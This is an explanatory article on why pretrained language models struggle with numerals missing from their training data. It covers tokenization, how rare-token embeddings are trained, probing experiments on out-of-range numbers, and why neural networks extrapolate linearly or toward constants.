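# Why pretrained language models fail on numerals absent from their training data

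## What counts as a numeral the model has never seen?

Language models learn from large amounts of text to estimate which word or symbol is likely to come next. Most learn numerals the way they learn words, from the contexts in which each one appears. But there are infinitely many numerals, so every model eventually receives one that was not in its training text. Researchers have reported since at least 2018 that models do badly on "unseen" numerals. However, they have used the word for several different situations, and results about one are often cited as evidence about another.

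Changing the scale of the numbers in a text can easily produce numerals a model has never seen. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Have You Seen That Number?*, used *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a reading test of 96,000 questions that require adding, counting or sorting things in a paragraph. They multiplied the counts, quantities and sums of money in the evaluation passages by 100 and adjusted the questions and answers to match. In an American football report shown on their conference poster, a 45-yard field goal (a kick between two posts) becomes a 4,500-yard one. No stadium is that long, but the reasoning stays the same, since the longest kick is still the longest. Across the whole test, GenBERT, a model with extensive extra training in arithmetic, answered 68.8% of the original questions exactly right and 42.8% of the altered ones.

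GenBERT had almost certainly seen the numeral 4,500, because the string is common and the model's pretraining text includes English Wikipedia. But the model lacked practice with distances of that size. A language model can go through more than one kind of training, so whether a numeral counts as unseen depends on which kind is meant.

### Numerals, tokens and the stages of training

Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, define a number as a mathematical object with a magnitude and a numeral as the written symbol for it. "4500" and "4,500" are two numerals for one number. A language model receives only the numeral, as a string of characters, so it must learn in training any link between the string "4500" and a quantity, such as the fact that 4500 exceeds 45.

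Before a model processes a string, it cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two common ways of doing this with the numeral 31415926535. The first two generations of Meta's Llama models cut it into eleven single digits, while Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o cut it into 314, 159, 265 and 35. BERT, the 2018 Google model on which GenBERT is based, is less regular. In an example from the poster on the football passages, it cuts 21260 into 212 and 60, but 21262 into 212, 6 and 2.

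For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The rest of the model receives a numeral only as the embeddings of its tokens. Embeddings get their values during pretraining, the first stage of training, which needs no human labels. Developers hide a word in the text, or the next word, and adjust the model to improve its guess. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of worked examples of one task, such as DROP passages with questions and answers.

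A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a property from a larger model's embeddings. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes to take the embedding of "71" and output 71.0. They trained each probe on a random 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the other 20%. If the probe comes close on the held-out integers, the embeddings must carry information about size, because they are its only input. With GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings from 2014, the probe's root-mean-square error on the integers from 0 to 99 was 2.23. With random vectors in place of GloVe's, it was 29.86, about the error of a probe that always predicts the middle of the range. Testing on held-out values inside the training range is called interpolation, and testing on values beyond it is called extrapolation.

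So a single result can depend on three training sets: the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples and the probe's list of integers. A numeral may be common in one and missing from another.

### Four kinds of unseen numeral

Four situations go under the name "unseen" in the literature, and each raises a question of its own.

| Term | What is missing | Question that takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-vocabulary numeral | The vocabulary has no entry for it, and an "unknown" symbol takes its place | How does pretraining leave rare numerals poorly represented? |
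| Out-of-domain numeral | The string never occurs in the pretraining text, though known tokens can spell it | Does it matter how often a numeral appeared in the pretraining text? |
| Out-of-range number | The value lies outside the range on which a probe or task model trained | What do probes find outside the range of numbers they were trained on? What goes wrong in tasks that depend on reading numbers? |
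| Over-length numeral | It has more digits than the numerals on which the model practised | Can current models handle numerals longer than those they have practised on? |

Out-of-vocabulary numerals are mostly a problem of older models, which gave each whole word or numeral its own vocabulary entry. GloVe has 400,000 entries, and Spithourakis and Riedel counted 15,164 numerals among them. A numeral outside the vocabulary had no embedding, so these models replaced it with the same "unknown" symbol they used for any other missing word. *Learning Numeral Embeddings* (Jiang, Nian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Jeff is 190, so he should wear size XXL", which makes sense if 190 is a height in centimetres, but not if 190 is changed to 160. If neither numeral is in the vocabulary, the model receives the same input for both sentences.

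The unknown symbol also made models look better than they were. Spithourakis and Riedel trained models on records from a London chest hospital, with a vocabulary of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Numerals made up 4.3% of the running text but more than 40% of the distinct tokens, so many were left out of the vocabulary. A standard model reached a perplexity of 12 on numerals, making it roughly as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of a twelve-sided die. But a prediction of "unknown" counted as correct whenever the true numeral was outside the vocabulary. When Spithourakis and Riedel spread that symbol's probability over all the different numerals it stood for, the perplexity rose to 58,444. Current models avoid this problem because their vocabularies contain the ten digits, so they can spell any numeral.

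A numeral can be new to a model even if all its tokens are common, because the whole string never occurred in the pretraining text. This is the strict meaning of "out-of-domain numeral". Sharma, Taware and colleagues (2024), in *Laying Anchors*, looked for such numerals using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with just over 100 million tokens. Every integer up to 1,000 occurs in it, so the absent ones are all larger. Their tests ran up to 10 billion, and most integers in that range are absent. Numerals make up 2.4% of the collection's tokens, or about two and a half million, so even if none repeated, it could contain only about one in four thousand of those integers.

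Showing that a numeral is absent from a model's training text requires access to that text. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) could count integers in the pretraining data of GPT-J and two smaller models because the developers had published all 800 gigabytes of it. They point out that OpenAI had not published GPT-3's data. Outsiders can only guess which numerals such a model has never seen.

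A numeral's absence from training does more damage when the vocabulary has a separate token for each integer, because the model can't represent the number with smaller pieces. If the token for 64 never occurs in training, its embedding is still random at test time. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) explains this for models that learn to count from scratch.

An out-of-range number is missing from a training set used after pretraining, but the pretraining text may well contain the numeral. Wallace and colleagues trained a probe to pick the largest of five integers between 0 and 150, then tested it on integers from 151 to 160. With GloVe embeddings, it chose correctly 19% of the time, while random guessing would get 20%. Wallace and colleagues had made sure that GloVe had an embedding for every integer in the test, so the numerals were new only to the probe. This leaves open whether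 the embeddings lack the information or the probe cannot use it beyond the values it trained on.

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) tested over-length numerals in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. They trained Google's T5 models on arithmetic with 15-digit numerals and tested them on 20 digits. Accuracy was zero at all three sizes they list, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Being over-length is different from being out of range, even though any 20-digit whole number is larger than any 15-digit one. For a probe whose training stopped at 150, the numeral 151 is out of range but no longer than before, while 3.14159265358979 has 15 digits and a value just above three. A longer numeral adds positions that the model has to keep aligned. How many it adds depends on the tokens. A 10-digit and a 12-digit numeral both take four tokens in GPT-4o, but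 ten and twelve in Llama 2.

The 4,500-yard field goal fits none of the four neatly. Kim and colleagues call their altered numbers "unseen" and "out-of-range" relative to the DROP training passages. But the quantities in those passages run up to 4,000,160, with a median of 27. So 4,500 is within the range but far above most of the values, and GenBERT probably had some practice with quantities of that size, but very little.

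### Where "out-of-domain numeral" comes from

The term "out-of-domain numerals" developed over three papers by Mandar Sharma and Naren Ramakrishnan of Virginia Tech with various co-authors. In *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022) cited Wallace and colleagues and wrote that pretrained models acquire some notion of numeric scale, but that it does not extend to numerals "outside of the training set". *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency*, by the same three authors (2023), added the label "out-of-domain" and a citation to Razeghi and colleagues. *Laying Anchors* then defined out-of-domain numerals as those "not seen in the training set" and, citing both Wallace and Razeghi, stated that language models often fail to extrapolate to them.

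Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Razeghi and colleagues tested numerals absent from a language model's pretraining text. In Wallace and colleagues' extrapolation tests, the training set belonged to a probe or to a model that answers DROP questions, and the numerals they fed to GloVe all had embeddings. "Training set" can mean either a probe's integers or a language model's text, which is probably why the two were confused. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2020 that Wallace and colleagues did not study out-of-vocabulary numerals. Razeghi and colleagues did study pretraining text, but they compared common numerals with even more common ones. The first operands in their arithmetic questions were below 100 and among the 200 most frequent numbers, and even the "rare" ones occurred on the order of millions of times. Accuracy rose with frequency, so poor accuracy on unseen numerals is plausible,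 but they tested no numerals with a frequency near zero.

Researchers also use the label "out-of-domain" in different ways. Sharma and colleagues (2023) use it in their experiments for numbers outside the training range. They trained models on arithmetic with operands up to a limit, then tested them on larger ones. GenBERT's accuracy fell from 100% below the limit to 1.32% just above it. Zhou and colleagues use the label for numerals longer than those in training. They trained models to add numerals of up to ten digits, and when one operand had 11 to 15 digits, none of the 5,000 answers was exactly right.

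This doesn't make the claim about absent numerals false. *Laying Anchors* tests numerals that are missing from WikiText-103, and probes recovered their values at least as accurately as those of similarly large numerals that occur there. But two of the tested models, GenBERT and MWP-BERT, build on the original BERT, which Google pretrained on far more text than WikiText-103 contains. Numerals missing from WikiText-103 may well have been in BERT's training data.

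## How does pretraining leave rare numerals poorly represented?

No collection of text is large enough to include most numerals. WikiText-103 has room for only about one in four thousand of the integers up to ten billion, but newer collections are much larger. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) counts how often numbers occur in Dolma, a public collection of 3 trillion tokens. If 2.4% of those tokens are numerals, as in WikiText-103, Dolma has about 72 billion numerals, or seven for every integer up to ten billion. Most of those integers are probably still missing, because people write a small set of numerals over and over. There are 9 trillion 13-digit integers, so Dolma could include at most a third of them even if every token were a different one.

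### Which numerals people write

In December 2004, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira collected Google's page counts for the integers from 1 to 100,000. Their paper, *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, found that the count for numbers not ending in zero fell in proportion to n to the power −1.3, so a number ten times as large appeared on about one-twentieth as many pages. Ordinary numbers close to 777 appeared on about 8.2 million of the 8 billion pages Google then covered. If the same rule holds further out, an ordinary number near 7.8 million would appear on about 50. Powers of ten were much more common, and their counts dropped only by a factor of about three from one to the next. Years were the most common of all. The numeral 2004 was on 3 billion pages, about twenty times as many as 1000.

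Ten years later, van Hage, Ploeger and Hoeksema counted numerals in English Wikipedia and in 3.8 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for *Number Frequency on the Web* (2014). Both had the same peak just below the current year, by then 2012, and the peak was wider and stronger in Wikipedia, which is full of historical dates. Round numbers stood out, as did numbers that name something, such as 737 (the Boeing) and 90210 (the Beverly Hills postcode). Very large numbers formed a long, sparse tail.

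WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is just as lopsided. About a million of its numerals, or 41.8%, have four digits. Spread evenly, that would be more than 100 occurrences for each of the 9,000 four-digit integers. Yet Sharma and colleagues were able to test numerals between 1,000 and 10,000 that never occur in it.

Writing habits make large numerals rarer still. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.7 million occurrences of numbers in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word sample of British English, in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*. People round numbers, so they may report 99 listeners at a lecture as 100. Writers mostly use digits for numbers from 10 to 999,999, but from a million upwards they often mix digits and words, as in "8 million". Training data may therefore contain many mentions of the quantity eight million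 but very few instances of the string 8,000,000. Different spellings of the same number further divide the examples a model can learn from.

Individual digits also occur with uneven frequency. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of pretraining text follow Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. This may bias which digits a model writes when it is unsure, but it is very unlikely to prevent the model from learning a usable representation of 9, since even the rarest digit occurs a huge number of times.

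The same unevenness kept many numerals out of older models' vocabularies. Jiang and colleagues note that numerals make up 6.15% of the distinct tokens in English Wikipedia but only 3.79% of GloVe's entries.

### What one training step changes

Being in the vocabulary doesn't guarantee a good representation. To see why, one has to look at how training adjusts a token's vectors. A model uses two for each token: an input embedding, which it reads when the token occurs in the text, and an output vector, which it uses to predict the token. At each position the model condenses the surrounding text into a vector h and compares h with every output vector. Writing o(i) for the output vector of token i, the probability the model gives to token i is

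p(i) = exp(h · o(i)) / Σ exp(h · o(j)),

where the dot product h · o(i) grows as the two vectors line up, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. This formula is the softmax. If the correct token is t, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −log p(t) = −h · o(t) + log Σ exp(h · o(j)).

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, write out the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. Differentiating with respect to o(t) gives −(1 − p(t)) h, and with respect to any other output vector o(i) it gives p(i) h. Training moves each vector a small step η against its gradient:

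- the correct token: o(t) becomes o(t) + η (1 − p(t)) h
- every other token: o(i) becomes o(i) − η p(i) h

Each training step pulls the output vector of the correct next token towards the context vector h and pushes all the others away from it. Suppose the text is "The war ended in 1945", each year has its own token, and the model gives 1945 a probability of 0.6 and 1944 a probability of 0.2. Then the vector for 1945 moves towards h with weight 0.4, and the vector for 1944 moves away with weight 0.2. If a token never occurs in the text, every step pushes its vector away from the context vector.

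The input embedding, by contrast, is used only when its token appears in the text the model is reading, so its gradient is zero at every other step. If a token occurs three times in pretraining, its input embedding gets three useful updates, and if it never occurs, the embedding gets none. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that only weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step, can otherwise change the embedding. An absent token's input embedding therefore drifts towards zero if training uses weight decay and otherwise keeps its random starting value. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vector for the input and output embeddings ("tied" embeddings), so an absent token's input embedding also receives the output embedding's updates.

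Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested whether the pushes harm rare tokens. They trained a small Transformer on WikiText-103 and sorted its vocabulary into frequent, medium and rare tokens. Perplexity was 17 on the frequent tokens, 224 on the medium ones and 814 on the rare ones. They then switched off parts of the gradient for the rare tokens. Perplexity on these tokens was almost ten times as high with the pushes from contexts where a common token was the answer as it was without them. Switching off all training of the rare tokens was worse, at 3,018, because it removed the pull as well. Yu and colleagues then scaled down the harmful push according to each token's rarity. In that experiment, perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75 and overall perplexity stayed at 15.5.

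The rare tokens' vectors also bunched together early in training. According to Land and Bartolo, this happens because tokens that are never the correct next token receive similar updates, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. If a vocabulary includes whole numerals as tokens, the vector for a rare numeral may therefore be more similar to the vectors of other rare strings than to the vector of the next number.

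Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk think the pushes are only part of the explanation. In each training step the pulls and pushes add up to zero over the whole vocabulary, so by themselves they can't shift the vectors as a group. The shift comes from Adam, the usual method for choosing step sizes, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients for that parameter. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps. According to the relation the researchers measured, a token 10,000 times rarer than another takes steps about 100 times larger for the same gradient. When they gave every token the same scaling in a 125-million-parameter model, the agreement of its embeddings with human ratings of word similarity rose from 15 to 55, where 100 is perfect. The model's loss fell only from 3.14 to 3.12. Embeddings can evidently be quite poor without much effect on average prediction,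 probably because common tokens dominate the average.

Neither team looked at numerals separately, but the equations make no distinction between numerals and words.

Land and Bartolo looked for these traces in real models. They searched for tokens with unusually short input embeddings, or with output vectors close to those of tokens known to be unused, and then prompted the model to repeat each one. In OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, both measures correlated with how often a token occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude in frequency. In the models they tested, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was so under-trained that the model could not repeat it. OLMo and GPT-NeoX share a vocabulary built from GPT-NeoX's training text. The test confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo, which was trained on different text.

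The bad tokens that Land and Bartolo list are mostly usernames, scraps of code and pieces of non-English words. Digit strings short enough to have their own token are usually common, so the gradient account applies most directly to older models that represented whole numerals as single units. In a current model, a numeral absent from training still consists of well-trained tokens, but the model has not been trained on that combination.

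The length of a token's vector is an unreliable sign of rarity. In the models without tied embeddings that Land and Bartolo examined, absent tokens have short input embeddings. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's tied models trained with ordinary Adam, rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found longer vectors for mid-range numbers in a model for searching financial text, and used length as a stand-in for rarity. The model had no consistent advantage on the numbers classed as frequent by this measure, which is some evidence against the idea that more exposure helps. But the frequencies were inferred from the vectors, and every number in the comparison was common enough to have its own vocabulary entry.

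### Why a near miss costs as much as a wild one

The loss depends only on p(t), the probability of the correct token, so it doesn't reflect how close a wrong numeral is to the right one. Suppose a model has a token for each year and gives the correct answer, 1999, a probability of 0.5. The loss is about 0.69 whether the other half goes to 1998 or to 3. The update pushes 1998 away from the context with weight 0.5 in the first case, and pushes 3 away with the same weight in the second.

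Spithourakis and Riedel tested a standard softmax model on hospital records, comparing the value of the numeral it ranked most likely with the true value. The median error was 12.7, against 34.5 for always guessing the median value in the data, so the model had learned a good deal about size. But its average percentage error was 622%, worse than the 426% from the constant guess. The model was usually roughly right but occasionally very far off, as one would expect when training treats every wrong numeral alike. A model that predicted numerals by value reduced the median error to 6.9.

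Splitting numerals into digits reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model that reads and writes single digits predicts 1999 in four steps, and its loss is the sum over those steps. If it puts most of its probability on 1998, its loss is low on the first three digits and high on the last. If it puts most of its probability on 2000, its loss is high on the first digit, even though 2000 is just as close to 1999. Sharing leading digits lowers the loss, but numbers close in value don't always share them.

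### How tokenizers cut neighbouring numerals

Most tokenizers of the past decade choose their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the pair that occurs together most often in a body of text, adds it to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). The tokenizer then splits new strings by applying the same merges in the same order. Which digit strings become tokens therefore depends on how often people wrote them. Singh and Strouse mapped every three-digit string in GPT-3's vocabulary and found that nearly all the multiples of ten had their own token, but they found no other clear structure.

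GPT-2's vocabulary (OpenAI, 2019) has individual tokens for 916 of the first 10,000 integers, according to the blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023). These include every integer up to 521 and every year from 1930 to 2020, so the vocabulary reproduces the peaks that Dorogovtsev and colleagues found on the web. The tokenizer splits the other integers into two or three pieces. The examples below come from that post and from another, *bpe blues +*.

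| Numeral | Tokens in GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| 2249 | 2, 249 |
| 2250 | 22, 50 |
| 2251 | 225, 1 |
| 3500 | 35, 00 |
| 4500 | 4, 500 |
| 4761 | 4, 76, 1 |

The consecutive integers 2249, 2250 and 2251 share no tokens, so the model gets three unrelated pairs of embeddings and nothing in the input marks the numbers as neighbours. The first token isn't a reliable guide to size either, because it can stand for thousands, hundreds or tens depending on how many digits follow. To tell that 2251 is greater than 2249, a model has to compare "225 then 1" with "2 then 249", and it must learn how to do this for every combination of splits. According to *bpe blues +*, 95.7% of four-digit numerals have two tokens, 2.4% have three and 2.0% have one.

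The 2023 post concludes that GPT models must memorise nearly all two-digit and most three-digit sums, but it infers this from the vocabulary and does not test a model. It is safer to conclude only that splitting numerals irregularly into tokens gives a model more patterns to learn and fewer examples of each. This hurts rare numerals more than common ones.

Several developers have since replaced frequency with a fixed rule for digits. According to Singh and Strouse, Google's PaLM and Mistral split numerals into single digits, as the early Llama models do, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 take three digits at a time from the left and have a token for every string of up to three digits. The same blogger titled a follow-up post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024). But a rule for grouping digits isn't enough if frequency still decides which groups become tokens. In an example from *TokSuite*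 (2025), the tokenizer first divides 12345 into 123 and 45, but 123 isn't in the vocabulary, so the result is 1, 23 and 45. Singh and Strouse list GPT-J and the 2024 version of OLMo among the models that kept the old method, pure byte-pair encoding.

Even a perfectly regular tokenization rule splits some consecutive numbers differently. If a tokenizer takes three digits at a time from the left, 9999 becomes 999 and 9, while 10000 becomes 100 and 00. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still names tokenization as a root cause of number errors, alongside discontinuous embeddings and the distribution of the training data. For current models, mismatches like this one support that claim better than the irregularities in GPT-2's vocabulary do.

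### How shared contexts bring neighbours together

Despite these obstacles, embeddings do carry some information about the size of numerals. The probes of Wallace and colleagues recovered values from GloVe embeddings quite well. This information comes from context. Neighbouring numbers appear in similar sentences because most quantities people write about vary gradually. Reports of adults' heights use 178 and 179 almost interchangeably, and a sentence about a football season could as easily mention 1998 as 1999.

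Under the update rule, a token's output vector after training is its random starting value, plus a weighted sum of the contexts h in which it was the answer, minus a weighted sum of the other contexts. If 1998 and 1999 are the answer in thousands of similar contexts, the sums for the two tokens are nearly equal, so their vectors end up similar. Skip-gram, an older method for training word embeddings, works in much the same way. It adjusts each word's vector to line up with the vectors of the words within a few positions of it, so numerals that appear near the same words develop similar vectors.

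Embeddings learn only coarse information about numerals from context, however. Sentences contain enough information to distinguish a year from a shoe size, but little to distinguish 1990 from 1991. Jiang and colleagues trained skip-gram embeddings on a billion words of Wikipedia and tested the 2,342 most frequent numerals. In 96% of cases, a numeral's vector was closer to that of the nearest number in the set than to that of the farthest. It was closer to that of the nearest number than to that of the second nearest in only 51% of cases, which is about chance. The nearest number had the closest vector of all only 12% of the time, and on average it ranked 144th.

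A rare numeral appears in only a handful of contexts, which are a poor sample of its uses. If 48213 occurs twice, once as a catalogue number and once as a stadium attendance, its vector reflects only those two sentences and its random initial values. 48214 may occur only as a postcode and in a line of a table. Nothing in these contexts then gives the two numerals similar vectors, and the updates that both receive move them towards the other rare tokens.

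Direct measurements of how well embeddings represent rare numerals are scarce, partly because Jiang and colleagues limited their distance test to frequent ones. They also ran a harder test, in which they removed a numeral from each of 1,400 Wikipedia sentences and had the model rank all 1,400 removed numerals as candidates for each gap. Ordinary skip-gram embeddings, with one "unknown" vector for every numeral outside the vocabulary, ranked the correct numeral about 600th on average, compared with about 700th for random ranking. A version that built each numeral's vector from its digits ranked it 357th, so much of the weakness came from numerals that had no vector of their own.

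A model may also need a minimum amount of evidence to form a representation reliably. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often pairs of terms occurred together in OLMo's training batches. Once the average count for a type of fact passed a threshold, a simple linear map could consistently retrieve facts of that type from the model's internal state. The study concerns facts in general, so it doesn't establish whether numerals have such a threshold.

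When the tokenizer splits a numeral into pieces, training on its context adjusts the embeddings of those pieces. GPT-2, for example, splits 2249 into 2 and 249 but 2250 into 22 and 50, so near-identical sentences containing the two numerals adjust different embeddings. Each piece's embedding is also shaped by the contexts of every other numeral that contains the piece, whatever the numeral's size. The embeddings of the pieces therefore can't record that 2249 and 2250 are neighbours, however often both occur. Only the model's later layers, which combine the pieces, can learn that link, and they need enough examples of each combination to do so.

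## What do probes find outside the range of numbers they were trained on?

The claim that language models fail on numerals outside their training set comes, by way of papers by Sharma and colleagues, from probing experiments that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019. Wallace's group had found that a question-answering model compared numbers well until they made the numbers larger. Either the model or its embeddings could have caused the failure, so they trained probes on the embeddings alone. The pretrained embeddings date from 2018 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but the experiments remain the main evidence on how probes perform on numbers beyond their training range.

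### Three tasks on held-out integers

In the list maximum task, the probe received the embeddings of five numbers and had to pick the largest. In the decoding task, it received one embedding and had to output the number's value. In the addition task, it received two embeddings and had to output the sum of the two numbers, though it was never given each number's value during training. The list maximum probe was an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence item by item. For decoding and addition, Wallace and colleagues used a three-layer network, and they also tried linear regression for decoding.

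For each range, they averaged results over five random 80/20 splits of the integers into training and held-out sets, using the same splits for every embedding. The pretrained embeddings stayed fixed throughout.

The researchers compared several kinds of embedding. GloVe and word2vec store one vector per numeral, BERT cuts numerals into pieces, and ELMo, a 2018 language model, builds a vector from the numeral's characters. They also trained two small character-reading networks together with the probe, an LSTM and a CNN, which slides filters across short runs of characters. Random vectors and an untrained character CNN served as controls. The table gives the percentage of lists in which the probe picked the largest number, where guessing would score 20%.

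| Embedding | Held-out integers, range 0–99 | Held-out integers, range 0–9,999 | Trained on 0–150, tested on 151–160 | Trained on 0–150, tested on 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 16 | 21 | 17 | 15 |
| word2vec | 90 | 71 | 14 | 11 |
| GloVe | 90 | 72 | 19 | 21 |
| BERT | 95 | 52 | 35 | 14 |
| ELMo | 98 | 76 | 65 | 38 |
| Character CNN, untrained | 97 | 84 | 80 | 41 |
| Character CNN, trained | 97 | 88 | 81 | 73 |
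| Character LSTM, trained | 98 | 76 | 88 | 82 |

On held-out integers inside the training range, every pretrained embedding did far better than random vectors. BERT scored 95% on 0–99, but only 62% on 0–999 and 52% on 0–9,999. Wallace and colleagues suspect that its word pieces cause the drop, because two numbers close in value, such as 21260 and 21262, can have quite different pieces.

The test probably explains part of the fall. To keep the lists from being too easy, the researchers drew numbers close together, using random offsets with a variance of 1% of the range. The typical offset was therefore about 1 for the range 0–99 and about 10 for 0–9,999. Relative to the range, the numbers in the larger range were ten times closer together, so the probe had to distinguish relatively smaller differences.

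Decoding deteriorated less. GloVe's root-mean-square error grew from 2.2 on 0–99 to 174 on 0–9,999, but both were about 2% of the range. BERT's error rose from 3% of the range to 4%, the trained character CNN's fell from 2.5% to 0.1%, and random vectors gave 29–30%. The ranking was similar for addition, where the error on 0–9,999 was 15 for the trained character CNN, 180 for GloVe, 455 for BERT and 4,389 for random vectors. So the pretrained embeddings did encode approximate size, even for numbers in the thousands.

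### Past the edge of the range

The results changed sharply when Wallace and colleagues tested the list-maximum probe on integers from 151 to 160, outside its training range of 0 to 150. GloVe scored no better than chance, but BERT scored 35%, ELMo 65% and the trained character LSTM 88%. When the test range extended to 200, ELMo dropped to 38% and BERT to 14%. BERT's below-chance score suggests that its probe was ordering some of the numbers backwards.

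The decoding probes also failed outside their training range. The researchers trained them on 80% of the integers from −500 to 500, then plotted their outputs for the full range from −2,000 to 2,000. Inside the training range, the outputs tracked the true values. Outside it, the errors differed by embedding. With word2vec, the output fell almost steadily as the true number rose. With BERT, it usually stayed near the highest training value, so a probe given the embedding of "2000" would output roughly 500.

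*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018) had reported a similar ceiling in a simulated agent trained to reach a red square at a specified time, given as a number between 5 and 12. When the number was larger, the agent still arrived at 12.

### Why a network carries on in a straight line

In the same paper, Trask and colleagues ran a cleaner test without embeddings, training small networks to output the number they received. The networks had three hidden layers of eight units. They were trained on numbers between −5 and 5, then tested on every integer from −1,000 to 1,000. Always answering 0 would have given an average error of 500. Networks with tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, averaged 494, and networks with ReLU units, the most common kind at the time, averaged 84. A network with no nonlinear units got almost everything right. The input was the number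 itself, so a poor representation of the input can't explain these errors.

The explanation lies in the shape of the functions such networks compute. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A network of ReLU units therefore draws a chain of straight pieces, with a corner wherever a unit switches on or off. Suppose a tiny network learns to square numbers from the examples 0, 1, 2 and 3. Writing R for a ReLU unit, one solution is

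f(x) = R(x) + 2R(x − 1) + 2R(x − 2).

This fits all four examples exactly, with f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, f(2) = 2 + 2 = 4 and f(3) = 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Above 2, all three units are on and no corners remain, so the function is the straight line 5x − 6. At 6 it gives 24 instead of 36, and at 10 it gives 44 instead of 100. Training placed the corners to fit the examples, and since there were no examples beyond 3, nothing pushed the network to add a corner there.

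Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a general version of this. Along any direction from the origin, the output of a ReLU network approaches a straight line, and the error in its slope shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The proof covers two-layer networks with infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training data, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

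Xu and colleagues also proved that the same networks extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data cover every direction from the origin. The experiment by Trask and colleagues met this condition, because its training numbers lay on both sides of zero. Their ReLU networks still had an error 17% as large as that from always answering 0. Small networks evidently don't always reach the ideal solution, even when it is available.

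How a network extrapolates also depends on its type of unit. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on the square function between −3 and 3. A network of 64 GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in Transformers, gave about 1,100 for an input of 200, where the right answer is 40,000. With sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, the output settled on plateaus near 20 and 23. But a ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x extrapolated with almost no error, because that function consists of two straight lines.

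More examples from inside the range wouldn't solve the problem. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that infinitely many functions agree on any finite training range, to within any chosen tolerance, and then diverge outside it. In one of its examples, a ninth-degree polynomial approximation to the sine function differs from the sine by less than 0.01 everywhere between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. A network fitted within that range has no evidence about which continuation is right, so its output outside the range depends on how the network is built.

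Networks don't always extrapolate in straight lines. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks with many inputs, using eight image and text datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions often drifted towards a constant, roughly the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mainly on the network's fixed internal constants. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two accounts by noting that bounded outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs favour a constant, while networks with few inputs and an unbounded output extrapolate in a straight line.

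A decoding probe has hundreds of inputs and an unbounded output, so it falls between these cases. For a probe trained on numbers from −500 to 500, the best constant answer is about 0. With BERT, the probe's outputs were flat, as the work of Kang and colleagues suggests, but near 500 rather than 0. With word2vec, they fell in a line, which fits the straight-line account better. Neither theory predicts the direction of the line, because that depends on how the embeddings are arranged.

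### Is the embedding or the probe at fault?

As a control, Wallace and colleagues replaced the embedding with the number's own value on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the input contained everything the probe needed. On held-out integers from 0 to 9,999, the decoding error was 276, worse than GloVe's 174. They tried many variants of the probe and still had trouble training it on large ranges. A large error can therefore come from the probe rather than from its input.

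The same logarithmic input shows that a probe can extrapolate badly even when its input encodes the number exactly. Suppose a ReLU probe is trained on numbers from 1 to 1,000, given as logarithms from 0 to 3, and has to output the number itself. The curve it must fit gets steeper as the logarithm increases, reaching a slope of about 2,300 near 3. Beyond 3, the probe continues at roughly that slope, so for 10,000, whose logarithm is 4, it outputs about 3,300. If the task had been to output the logarithm, a straight line would have fit exactly and the output would have been correct. Later probing studies often do predict the logarithm. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) chose it in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* because their numbers ran from two digits to ten.

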